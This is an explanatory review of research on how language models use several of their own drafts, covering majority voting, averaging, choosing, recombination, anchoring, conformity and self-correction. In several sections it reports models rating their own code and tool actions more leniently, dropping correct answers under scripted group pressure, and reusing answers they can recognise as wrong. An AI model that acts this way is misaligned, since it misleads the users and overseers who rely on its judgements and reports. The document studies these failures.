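# Do Language Models Choose or Average When Shown Several of Their Own Drafts?

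## What choosing, averaging and recombining mean, and when each helps

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Two runs on the same question can give different answers. Developers can collect several complete answers from one model, then either count how often each answer occurs or give them back to the model as drafts and ask for a final answer. This needs no retraining and no second model, which makes it attractive as a general way to correct mistakes, including outputs that are harmful or go against what the developers intended. How far it can correct them depends on whether the model picks one draft, settles somewhere in the middle, builds a new answer from parts of several, or makes little use of them.

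### Sampling, revision and aggregation

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, so repeated runs produce nearly the same text. Sampling draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, and one unusual word early in an answer can lead to different reasoning and a different result. Developers can make unlikely tokens more common by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

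In aggregation, the model reads several drafts and writes one final answer, whereas in revision it sees one earlier answer and may keep or change it. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical aggregation prompt for a programming task. The problem comes first, followed by the drafts under the heading "Reference Solutions" and then an instruction to review them and write a function that solves the problem. The prompt doesn't specify whether to pick a draft, merge several or start again.

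Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, model drafts from separate runs as independent draws once the question is fixed, like repeated rolls of the same, possibly loaded, die. A revised answer depends on the answer before it, so the formulas below do not apply to it.

### Five things a model can do with drafts

| Behaviour | What the model returns | Trace in the output |
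|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first | The answer of the draft that came first | The final answer follows position: reordering the drafts changes it |
| Choosing | The answer of one of the drafts, wherever it stands | The final answer always matches a draft, and is never right when every draft is wrong |
| Averaging | A value or text that lies between the drafts | A number inside the drafts' range that often equals none of them; in prose, a middle position |
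| Recombination | An answer from parts of several drafts that none of them gives as a whole | A new answer whose steps or items each appear in some draft |
| Fresh solve | A new attempt from the question alone | Answers vary as they would without the drafts, and can fall outside the drafts' range |

Keeping the first draft is a special case of choosing, and the only kind of choosing possible in revision. It has its own row because it can result from anchoring, which means staying closer to an answer already in view than the evidence warrants. A model that keeps its first draft because the draft holds up on inspection is not anchoring, but a reader can't tell the two cases apart from a single output.

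A majority vote is a different sort of thing from all five. A short program counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one, with no further model call. (When no answer has more than half the votes, the usual name is a plurality vote.)

A method's name does not determine whether it chooses, averages or recombines drafts. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes selectors, which return an existing response, from generative aggregators, whose output can differ from every input. But synthesised outputs often amount to a copy of one input, according to earlier findings cited in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026).

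Nor does a correct final answer settle it. Suppose the question is 6 × 7 − 12 and the model reads three drafts:

- The first draft gives the correct answer, 30.
- The second multiplies correctly to 42, slips in the subtraction and gives 32.
- The third makes 6 × 7 equal 40, subtracts correctly and gives 28.

The model then answers 30. It may have kept the first draft, or chosen it after comparing all three. It may have averaged, since the mean of 30, 32 and 28 is 30. It may have combined the second draft's multiplication with the third draft's subtraction, or redone the whole calculation. Without the first draft, an answer of 30 could not be a choice, but it could still come from averaging, recombining or solving afresh. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, uses the question 6 × 7 to make the same point, that accuracy alone does not distinguish selection,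 recombination and a fresh solve. Separating them takes an experiment, such as comparing the results with those of attempts made without the drafts.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Take drafts that are numbers, say estimates of a distance in kilometres. Each draft equals the true value, plus a systematic error b that is the same in every draft on this question, plus a random part that averages zero and has variance σ². The mean of n drafts is therefore off by b plus the mean of n random parts. Independent random parts partly cancel, which leaves them a variance of σ²/n, so the expected squared error of the mean is

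b² + σ²/n.

With b = 10 and σ = 20, one draft has an expected squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. The mean of four drafts has an expected squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. Averaging a hundred drafts brings it to 104, and no number of drafts brings it below 100, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the systematic error. The same holds for people who average their own repeated guesses.

The gain shrinks further if the drafts influence one another, for instance if the model could see the first when it wrote the second. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If γ is the correlation between the random parts of any two estimates, the squared error of the mean is b² + γσ² + (1 − γ)σ²/n. With γ = 0.5 in the example above, the squared error for four drafts is 350 instead of 200, and the error that remains however many drafts are averaged rises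 from 100 to 300.

So the value of averaging depends on how large b is relative to σ, and in tests of language models b has been large enough that averaging helped little. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small open-weight models on Fermi problems, which ask for order-of-magnitude estimates. Systematic error on the individual question made up about 87% of the squared error (measured on a logarithmic scale), and averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference rose from 31.6% for one draft to 33.4% for the average of thirty. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are implausible, which probably makes the systematic part look larger than it is. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a social group would find a comment toxic. Extra samples from one model again brought modest gains, because the samples barely differed.

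Averaging also presupposes that a point between two answers is a sensible answer. If two drafts of an algebra problem give 12 and 40, their mean of 26 is almost certainly wrong. The right way to combine answers depends on how the task scores them. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) sets out the standard cases:

- When the penalty is squared error, the best single answer is the mean of the model's distribution of answers.
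- For absolute error it is the median.
- If only an exact match counts, it is the most probable answer.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) extends this to answers with more structure. When the answer is a list and each wrong or missing item counts equally as an error, the best combination includes every item that appears in at least half of the drafts. For example, if three drafts list the oceans bordering Canada as Atlantic and Pacific, Pacific and Arctic, and Atlantic and Arctic, each ocean appears in two of the three drafts, so the combination includes all three. Recombining the drafts by counting alone gives the correct answer, which none of them contained. "Best" here treats the model's own distribution of answers as correct, so an ocean that most drafts wrongly include stays in.

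### Voting over samples

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting over a model's samples. The method prompts a model to write out its reasoning, samples many solutions, discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues conjectured that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

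The arithmetic of voting is simplest when only two answers are possible. Let each draft be right with probability p, independently. Five drafts produce a right majority when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives an exact expression for how much each extra pair of votes changes the vote's accuracy. The change is positive whenever p, the chance that a single draft is correct, is above one half, and negative whenever p is below it, because extra votes make the answer the model already favours more likely to win. At p = 0.6, accuracy rises from 60% with one draft to 65% with three and 68% with five. At p = 0.4, it falls from 40% to 35% to 32%.

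When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples per problem from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. More than half the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% because the right answer was still the most common one on many other problems. More samples would not raise it further, because the vote converges on the model's most common answer. On problems where that answer is wrong, further sampling only makes the wrong result more certain.

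A benchmark average can hide this. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it made a right answer less likely than a single sample did on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. A few large gains outweighed many small losses, as one would expect from the two-answer arithmetic on a test where the model is wrong more often than right.

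### Shared error

The systematic error b in the formula for averages and the wrong favourite answer in a vote are both forms of shared error, a mistake that recurs across drafts because the model that writes them tends to make it. Drafts can share an error and still be independent, just as rolls of a loaded die are independent but favour the same face.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while errors repeated in every sample were about as common or slightly more common. The repeated errors were also largely specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time.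 Agreement between different models is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between samples from one model.

Farmanfarmaian assembled sets of four wrong drafts on competition mathematics problems, then had the same model solve each problem without seeing the drafts. When these new attempts were wrong, their answers matched one of the four wrong answers 37% of the time on one contest and 51% on the other. Free-form mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so this much overlap reflects the model's tendency to reach the same ones repeatedly. A final answer that matches a wrong draft therefore doesn't prove that the model copied it.

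Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning at length before answering made two Qwen3 models wrong less often but made their wrong answers more alike. Each model was run with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the rate at which two wrong answers to the same problem coincided, which makes the remaining errors harder to spot by looking for disagreement. For the 8B model on 500 competition mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall benefit of voting changed little.

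### What a chooser needs

In the two-answer question with p = 0.4, a vote among five drafts is right 32% of the time. A perfect chooser would be right 92% of the time, because all five drafts are wrong with probability only 0.6⁵, or 8%. That gap explains much of the interest in having models read their own drafts, but it is easy to read too much into the 92%. With only two possible answers, five drafts contain both of them 91% of the time, and a chooser that sees both must still answer the original question, with only the drafts' reasoning as new information. It does better than the vote only if it can tell a right draft from a wrong one.

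A chooser that cannot judge the drafts on their merits can still look good on hard questions. Tossing a coin between the two answers whenever both appear would be right 47% of the time at p = 0.4, which beats the vote. At p = 0.6, the coin would be right 53% of the time, compared with 68% for the vote. A chooser that doesn't know whether a question is hard therefore has no reason to depart from the majority unless it can judge the drafts on their merits. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) calculate the gain in accuracy by subtracting the number of right votes overturned from the number of wrong votes corrected, then dividing by the number of questions.

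Correct drafts are easier to recognise on some tasks than on others. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a sum reaching a target from given numbers, finding a solution takes search but checking one takes only a few additions. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trained a separate model to choose among 32 samples and tested it on questions where both right and wrong samples occurred. On Countdown, its error rate was 3.1%, against 24.7% for majority voting. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 76.5%, against 75.4% for voting, a difference within the noise. Where most samples were already right, voting was nearly perfect, and on GSM8K the trained chooser did worse, at 92.7% against 99.7%. A trained chooser is therefore useful mainly on questions where the right drafts are outnumbered. An external signal, meaning information about correctness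 from outside the model such as the result of a software test, can also identify the right drafts there, without relying on the model's judgement.

Even a perfect chooser cannot return an answer that no draft contains. Ma and Zhang took 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. Voting among the samples gave the right answer 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases.

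### Recombination and fresh solves

For the other 57%, the model has to produce something new. Recombination can do this when the drafts fail in different places. Suppose a problem has two steps, and each draft has an independent 50% chance of getting each step right. One draft in four is then entirely right. With five drafts, there is a 76% chance that at least one is entirely right, but a 94% chance that each step is right in at least one draft. Recombination can therefore raise the success rate by up to 18 points over choosing. This requires harder judgement, because the model has to recognise the right version of every step, and picking steps at random brings the success rate back to 25%. Recombination also helps less when drafts share errors, because if every draft fails at the same step, there is no correct version of that step to use.

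A fresh solve does not depend on the drafts, so its chance of success is p, the same as for any single draft. Keeping the first draft does equally well on average. When most drafts are right, both methods ignore useful information in the other drafts. When every draft is wrong, keeping, choosing and voting all fail, but a fresh solve still succeeds with probability p. In that case p is usually low, because a run of wrong drafts suggests that the question is hard for the model.

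## Experiments that show, hide or relabel one earlier answer

Researchers can distinguish anchoring from a well-founded decision to keep a draft by asking a model the same question again, with its first answer visible in one condition and hidden in the other. If the model ends on its first answer more often when that answer is visible, the difference is the effect of seeing it. Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions with no intermediate answers between the options, so they measure how often a model keeps or switches its answer but cannot detect averaging.

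### Shown and hidden answers

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a named city. In a second turn, the model received advice and gave a final answer. The experimenters either left its first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". The advice supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The experimenters invented this adviser and made its answer agree with the model's first answer, oppose it, or read "xx" as well. When the first answer was hidden, the model was in effect solving the question afresh, with or without advice.

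Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. The comparison is cleanest with blank advice, where the model never changed an answer it could see but gave a different one about 12% of the time when the first was hidden (calculated from the published averages), since two samples can differ by chance. Under opposing advice, it switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown.

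Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options. They rescaled these to match how often the model was right, then compared its confidence after the advice with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the model gives its first answer an 80% chance of being right, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The chance that the first answer is right becomes

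0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

so an ideal reasoner would keep it.

Gemma's confidence matched this benchmark almost exactly when the first answer was hidden and the advice was blank. Showing the answer put confidence 21 percentage points above the benchmark, although a sample drawn from the model's own probabilities adds no information about the city. Psychologists call this form of anchoring a choice-supportive bias.

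The model overreacted to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, advice against that answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the prescribed size would take confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. If its initial confidence was below about 77%, the model usually switched even when the opposing adviser had a stated accuracy of 50%, which makes the advice uninformative on a two-option question. When the first answer was shown, opposing advice still moved confidence twice as far as the rule prescribes, after correcting for the boost from seeing the answer.

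The boost does not come from blind copying. In one control, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. When the experimenters replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own correct answer. So the model did reread the question, but it still left an obvious error in place about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also stuck to answers they could see.

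Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found the same pattern in three of four open-weight models. They asked for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, and kept the questions that a model first got right. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. Hiding the earlier answer also raised the rate from 39% to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 25% to 36% for Gemma-4-E4B, but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou had not planned this comparison, but differences this large suggest that anchoring is common and that its strength depends heavily on the model.

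### Does the answer have to be the model's own?

In another control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect vanished. Gemma switched from the first answer 33.2% of the time when that answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. They concluded that the model sticks to an answer because it is its own.

A later experiment points towards content instead. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026; Xinyi Ni, not the Ni of *Silent Dissent*) had Qwen3.5-27B write short worked solutions to four-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Ni then replayed each solution, either as the model's own previous turn or inside the user's message as another participant's work, and added a one-sentence note saying that another participant had given a certain answer, sometimes with an argument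 for it. The results below cover 100 questions that the model got right on only some trial runs.

| Advice | No earlier solution in view | Solution shown as the model's own | Same solution credited to another participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right first answers that ended wrong** | | | |
| None | 5.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answer, no argument | 27.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Wrong answer with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
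| **Wrong first answers that ended right** | | | |
| None | 21.4% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Right answer, no argument | 80.2% | 23.3% | 44.8% |
| Right answer with a true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% | 80.0% |

The two versions protected right answers about equally. After adjusting for changes that happen without advice, the replay reduced the damage from a bare wrong note by 22.3 points when the solution was labelled as the model's own and by 22.2 points when it was credited to someone else. Filler text of similar length gave no detectable protection. So for right answers, most of the effect comes from the solution's content, although the data don't rule out an ownership effect of about five points.

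The same replay also made wrong answers harder to correct. A note giving the correct answer without an argument fixed 80% of them when no solution was shown, but only 23% when the model saw its own faulty solution. The quoted version blocked fewer corrections, so ownership may matter more when the answer is wrong, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle this. Adding a correct argument to the note raised the correction rate from 23% to 71%. A revision step is therefore much more likely to correct a wrong draft if it gives reasons than if it only names another answer.

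The two experiments gave different results on ownership, perhaps because the models had different amounts of text to work with. Gemma saw a single letter and replied with one, while Qwen saw a worked solution and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering. When Ni replayed only the final letter, the version labelled as the model's own reduced the damage from a bare wrong note by 17.5 points, compared with 9.4 for the quoted version. That would fit a stronger ownership effect when there is no argument to weigh, but the comparison is weak because about a fifth of the outputs in the quoted condition hit the length limit.

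*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gives this reading some support. The researchers showed 12 open-weight models a unanimous wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group label, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. When the models reasoned before answering, most of these differences became small enough to be due to chance.

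Ni's result comes from one model on one benchmark, with extended reasoning switched off. In a check of the answer key, 11.2% of the answers examined were also disputed. On the questions whose answers passed the check, the protection against a bare wrong note was smaller, at about 15 points, but still about the same under either label.

### Judging a text in one's own turn

Ownership also affects how well models judge a text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, so the models were often capable of correcting it. The design does not separate authorship from position,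 because the model continues a reply in one case and starts a new one in the other.

Planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui moved errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. One would expect this of shared errors, because a model that tends to make a mistake will often accept it however it is labeled.

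In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the quality or risk of code and of actions taken with software tools. Models often gave the same item a better rating when it appeared in their own turn than in a user's message. Explicitly telling a model that it had written the item made little difference. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that one sentence crediting another model removed the bias, though rating work is a different task from answering a question.

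The bias also made the ratings less informative. In a test on software patches, the model rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time when it saw the patches in a user's message. The figure fell to 92% when it judged a patch from its own previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Revision usually leaves the draft in the model's own turn, which encourages this leniency. Aggregation prompts such as the one from Li and colleagues put all the drafts in the user's message, which should avoid most of it.

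### A law for the pull of a supplied answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a suggested answer changes a model's probabilities:

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) · exp(φ(y)).

- y is any possible answer to the question.
- q(y) is the probability that the model gives to y before it sees the suggestion.
- p(y) is the probability that it gives to y afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the results are rescaled so that they add up to one.
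- a measures how far the model over- or undercounts its own starting probabilities. At a = 0 it gives them their full weight, as Bayes' rule requires. A negative a flattens them.
- φ(y) is the pull of the suggestion. It is zero for every answer except the suggested one, and it depends on who is said to have made the suggestion, how it is worded and any check that the model makes.

In a question with two answers, A and B, the model starts with 80% on A and 20% on B, and a tool that is right 80% of the time reports B. The report multiplies the odds of B by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so φ(B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If a = 0, the odds of B become 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the two answers are equally likely. If a = −0.5, the model underweights its starting odds, which move towards even, from 0.25 to √0.25 = 0.5. The same report then raises the odds of B to 0.5 × 4 = 2, a probability of 67%, so the model switches to B.

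Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In arithmetic, the weight 1 + a was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured, so they all gave their starting view too little weight. The pull φ ranged from 7 to 36, and a pull of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

The formula can produce a lopsided response to advice, like the one in Kumaran and colleagues' data. Suppose the starting confidence is still 80%, the adviser is still right 80% of the time and a is still −0.5, but the advice multiplies the odds by 10 instead of 4. Opposing advice then lowers confidence in A from 80% to 17%, instead of the 50% given by Bayes' rule, so the drop is 2.1 times too large. Supporting advice raises it to 95% instead of 94%, so the rise is only 1.1 times too large. A model could therefore overreact to disagreement without being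 especially sensitive to it, if it gives too little weight to its own view and too much to the adviser's. Neither study tested this explanation.

The formula includes q, so a model should accept a suggestion more easily when it already partly favours it. Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's answers to find its most common wrong answer to a problem, then compared how often the model accepted that answer and other wrong numbers about equally far from the truth. All nine models accepted their own most common error more often. Gemma-4-31B accepted it 65% of the time, against 6% for the other wrong numbers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in leading models, which moved readily to suggestions close to their own output and hardly at all to distant ones.

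A model's own wrong drafts tend to contain its characteristic errors. If the law holds for drafts, a shared error does harm twice, because it recurs across the drafts and is the kind of error the model most readily accepts. This is an inference, since Kawada and Kellis presented every candidate as a tool's output or a user's statement, never as the model's own earlier work, and these labels mattered. Models gave their starting view less weight when a tool supplied the answer than when a user did, and "my calculator showed" persuaded them more than "I believe the answer is". No one has yet measured a and φ for a model's own drafts.

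Two further results would matter for aggregation if they carry over. Showing the model a wrong number close to the correct answer raised its success from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it could hardly ever solve, but cut it from 76% to 22% on problems it could usually solve. When two messages proposed the same answer, the second added less influence than the first, and an exact repeat added very little. Several near-identical drafts may therefore have less influence than you would expect from their number.

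### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

A perfect chooser recognises wrong drafts and avoids them. Kawada and Kellis found that models can often recognise a wrong draft but still fail to avoid it. They used logic puzzles in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. They gave each of twelve models an assignment that broke at least one condition and asked it to solve the puzzle. Every model returned the faulty assignment in 93% to 100% of trials.

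The same models usually rejected these assignments when asked only to check them. When they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90%, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty assignment when checking but used every one when solving. These rejection rates overstate the models' skill, because the check contained no valid assignments and a model that always objected would have scored 100%. A separate test on single conditions mixed valid and invalid cases, and eleven models scored between 67% and 100% on it, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were therefore able to check, but mostly did not use that ability when solving.

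One likely reason is that the models hardly deliberated. In physics and biology tasks that allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working, ten of the twelve models typically wrote 33 tokens or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, which wrote more, adopted wrong candidates 93% of the time when it had to answer at once, 45% in the third of trials with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest. The gap may therefore be narrower in models that reason at length by default. In an aggregation step, asking for a verdict on each draft does not ensure that the final answer follows the verdicts.

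### Holding on and giving way

In these results, models seem to keep their answers too often but also to change them too easily. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma showed both tendencies because two separate errors pushed its confidence in opposite directions. It was 21 points overconfident when it saw its own answer without advice, and 30 points underconfident when its answer was hidden and it received opposing advice. When it saw both its answer and opposing advice, the errors largely offset each other, leaving it about 9 points overconfident.

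Whether a model keeps or abandons its earlier answer depends on what the prompt contains. When it revises a draft with no outside input, it tends to keep the draft, even if the draft is wrong. A user's objection can also lead it to abandon a right answer, and how strongly it does so depends on the wording. In Ni's experiments, crediting a wrong note to an authority, or phrasing it with certainty, raised the error rate by 10 to 27 points. Even where the two errors cancel on average, the model can still keep a wrong answer on one question and abandon a right one on the next.

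Labelling an answer as the model's own can make the model less likely to choose it. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of one model exchange answers, with one answer labelled as the model's own and the other as a peer's. When the two disagreed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of taking the peer's answer was 61 percentage points higher than its rate of repeating its own. Removing the labels reduced this gap to 2 points. Both answers came from the same model and each copy saw the other's, so without labels the gap should average zero whatever rule the model follows. The small gap therefore does not show that the model had begun to judge the answers on their merits.

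Other models and tasks gave different results, so a model is not consistently more or less likely to favour an answer because it is its own. Mistral-7B favoured its own answers on grade-school math problems. In the group discussions studied in *Believed but Not Said* (2026), removing the names from agents' own earlier messages hardly changed how often they gave a false answer (53.1% with names, 53.9% without).

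Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found that a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer made 23 open-weight models drop a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions. Telling the models to resist lowered that rate but also made them reject groups that were right. Ni's replays had the same two effects. Making a model more or less resistant to other answers reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only better evidence about which answer is right reduces both.

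### Why self-preference cannot rank a model's own drafts

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models or people. Khullar and colleagues summarise the main findings. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this recognition to a preference for it. In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, finding that models score text higher when they assign it a higher probability. Some of the preference may also be justified, since a stronger model's answers are often better.

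A model's preference for its own writing cannot by itself explain how it picks among its drafts, because it wrote all of them. Suppose a judge scores each text by its quality and adds two points if it wrote the text. Five of its own drafts would all gain two points, so their order would not change. Authorship can affect the ranking only if the drafts appear to have different authors, for example if one is in the model's own turn and the rest are presented as other participants' work.

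Familiarity, however, varies between drafts, because some are more typical of the model than others. A judge that favoured probable text would lean towards the most typical draft. That would help on questions the model usually gets right, but where drafts share an error, it would favour the error.

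## Experiments that compare the first answer with the revised one

The simplest test of self-correction compares a model's accuracy before and after it revises its answers. If accuracy rises, the model may have found and repaired its errors, or it may have answered the question again under better conditions. In the second case, a fresh attempt under those conditions would be just as accurate without the draft.

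### Early claims and a better way of counting

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) sums up a dispute that began in 2023. That year Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, several times if needed, with no extra training. Their results suggested that self-criticism can improve answers. Huang and colleagues then found that models often failed to improve their answers on reasoning tasks without an external signal. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that the field had often overstated self-correction by testing it in impractical setups or making unfair comparisons.

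Later work added controls, most importantly a fresh attempt at the problem by the same model, and began to examine which tasks benefit from revision. Gains reported without such controls are hard to interpret. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested a range of correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The lower baseline suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, such as an unusable format. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5.3 points, slightly less than the 5.5 points gained by asking the model to reason step by step in a single pass.

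Accuracy before and after also hides how many answers changed in each direction. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these changes for 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and on questions about whether correlations support a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The largest gain on GSM8K belonged to Llama-3.1-8B:

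| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| **Wrong at first** | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| **Total** | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

Accuracy rose by 25.5 points, from 17.4% to 43.0%. Yet 44 of the 230 answers that were right at first became wrong, which is 19.1% of them. The harm barely shows in the total because the model had so few right answers to lose. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

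(1 − a) × r − a × h.

Llama corrected 35.0% of its wrong first answers (r) and changed 19.1% of its right ones to wrong (h). If the same rates held on a test where its first answers were 90% accurate, revision would lower its accuracy by about 14 points. At these rates, revision would raise accuracy only if the first answers were less than about 65% accurate.

Little or no net change can be just as misleading. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, because Zhang's procedure kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked to change it, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but it had corrected 27 wrong answers and replaced 31 right answers with wrong ones.

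Solving the question afresh would produce the second pattern. Two independent attempts at the same question under the same conditions are as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On average, then, a fresh attempt loses as many correct answers as it repairs wrong ones, however many answers it changes. Llama's 381 repairs and 44 losses therefore cannot come from a second attempt of the same kind as the first. Either the draft helped, or the second pass had something the first lacked, such as better instructions or more room to reason.

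One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the classifier. On Corr2Cause, however, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not always confirm that the test questions were separate from the training data.

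### People and models under the same instructions

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave the same revision task to five models and about ten to fifteen crowdworkers per dataset. Each answered a question with a short explanation, then saw the question again with an earlier answer and could keep or change it.

The researchers used three tasks. The mathematics task (709 items) is to pick which of four rationales best fits an already chosen answer to a problem. The film task (908 items) is to guess from a review what rating its writer gave, from 1 to 10. The third task has 250 questions about the order and timing of events.

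| Task | People, first → revised | Five models, relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 83.0% → 88.0% | −1.8% to +0.6% |
| Order of events (accuracy) | 38.2% → 40.0% | −3.0% to +2.2% |
| Film ratings (mean squared error) | 2.43 → 2.00 | error rose by 5.1% to 29.2% |

People improved on every task, while the models changed little on two and got worse on the third. People had more room to improve on film ratings, where even their revised answers had a larger average error than the first answers of four of the five models. The mathematics task is a fairer comparison, because people started with almost the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People's scores rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while Claude's fell from 82.9% to 81.5%.

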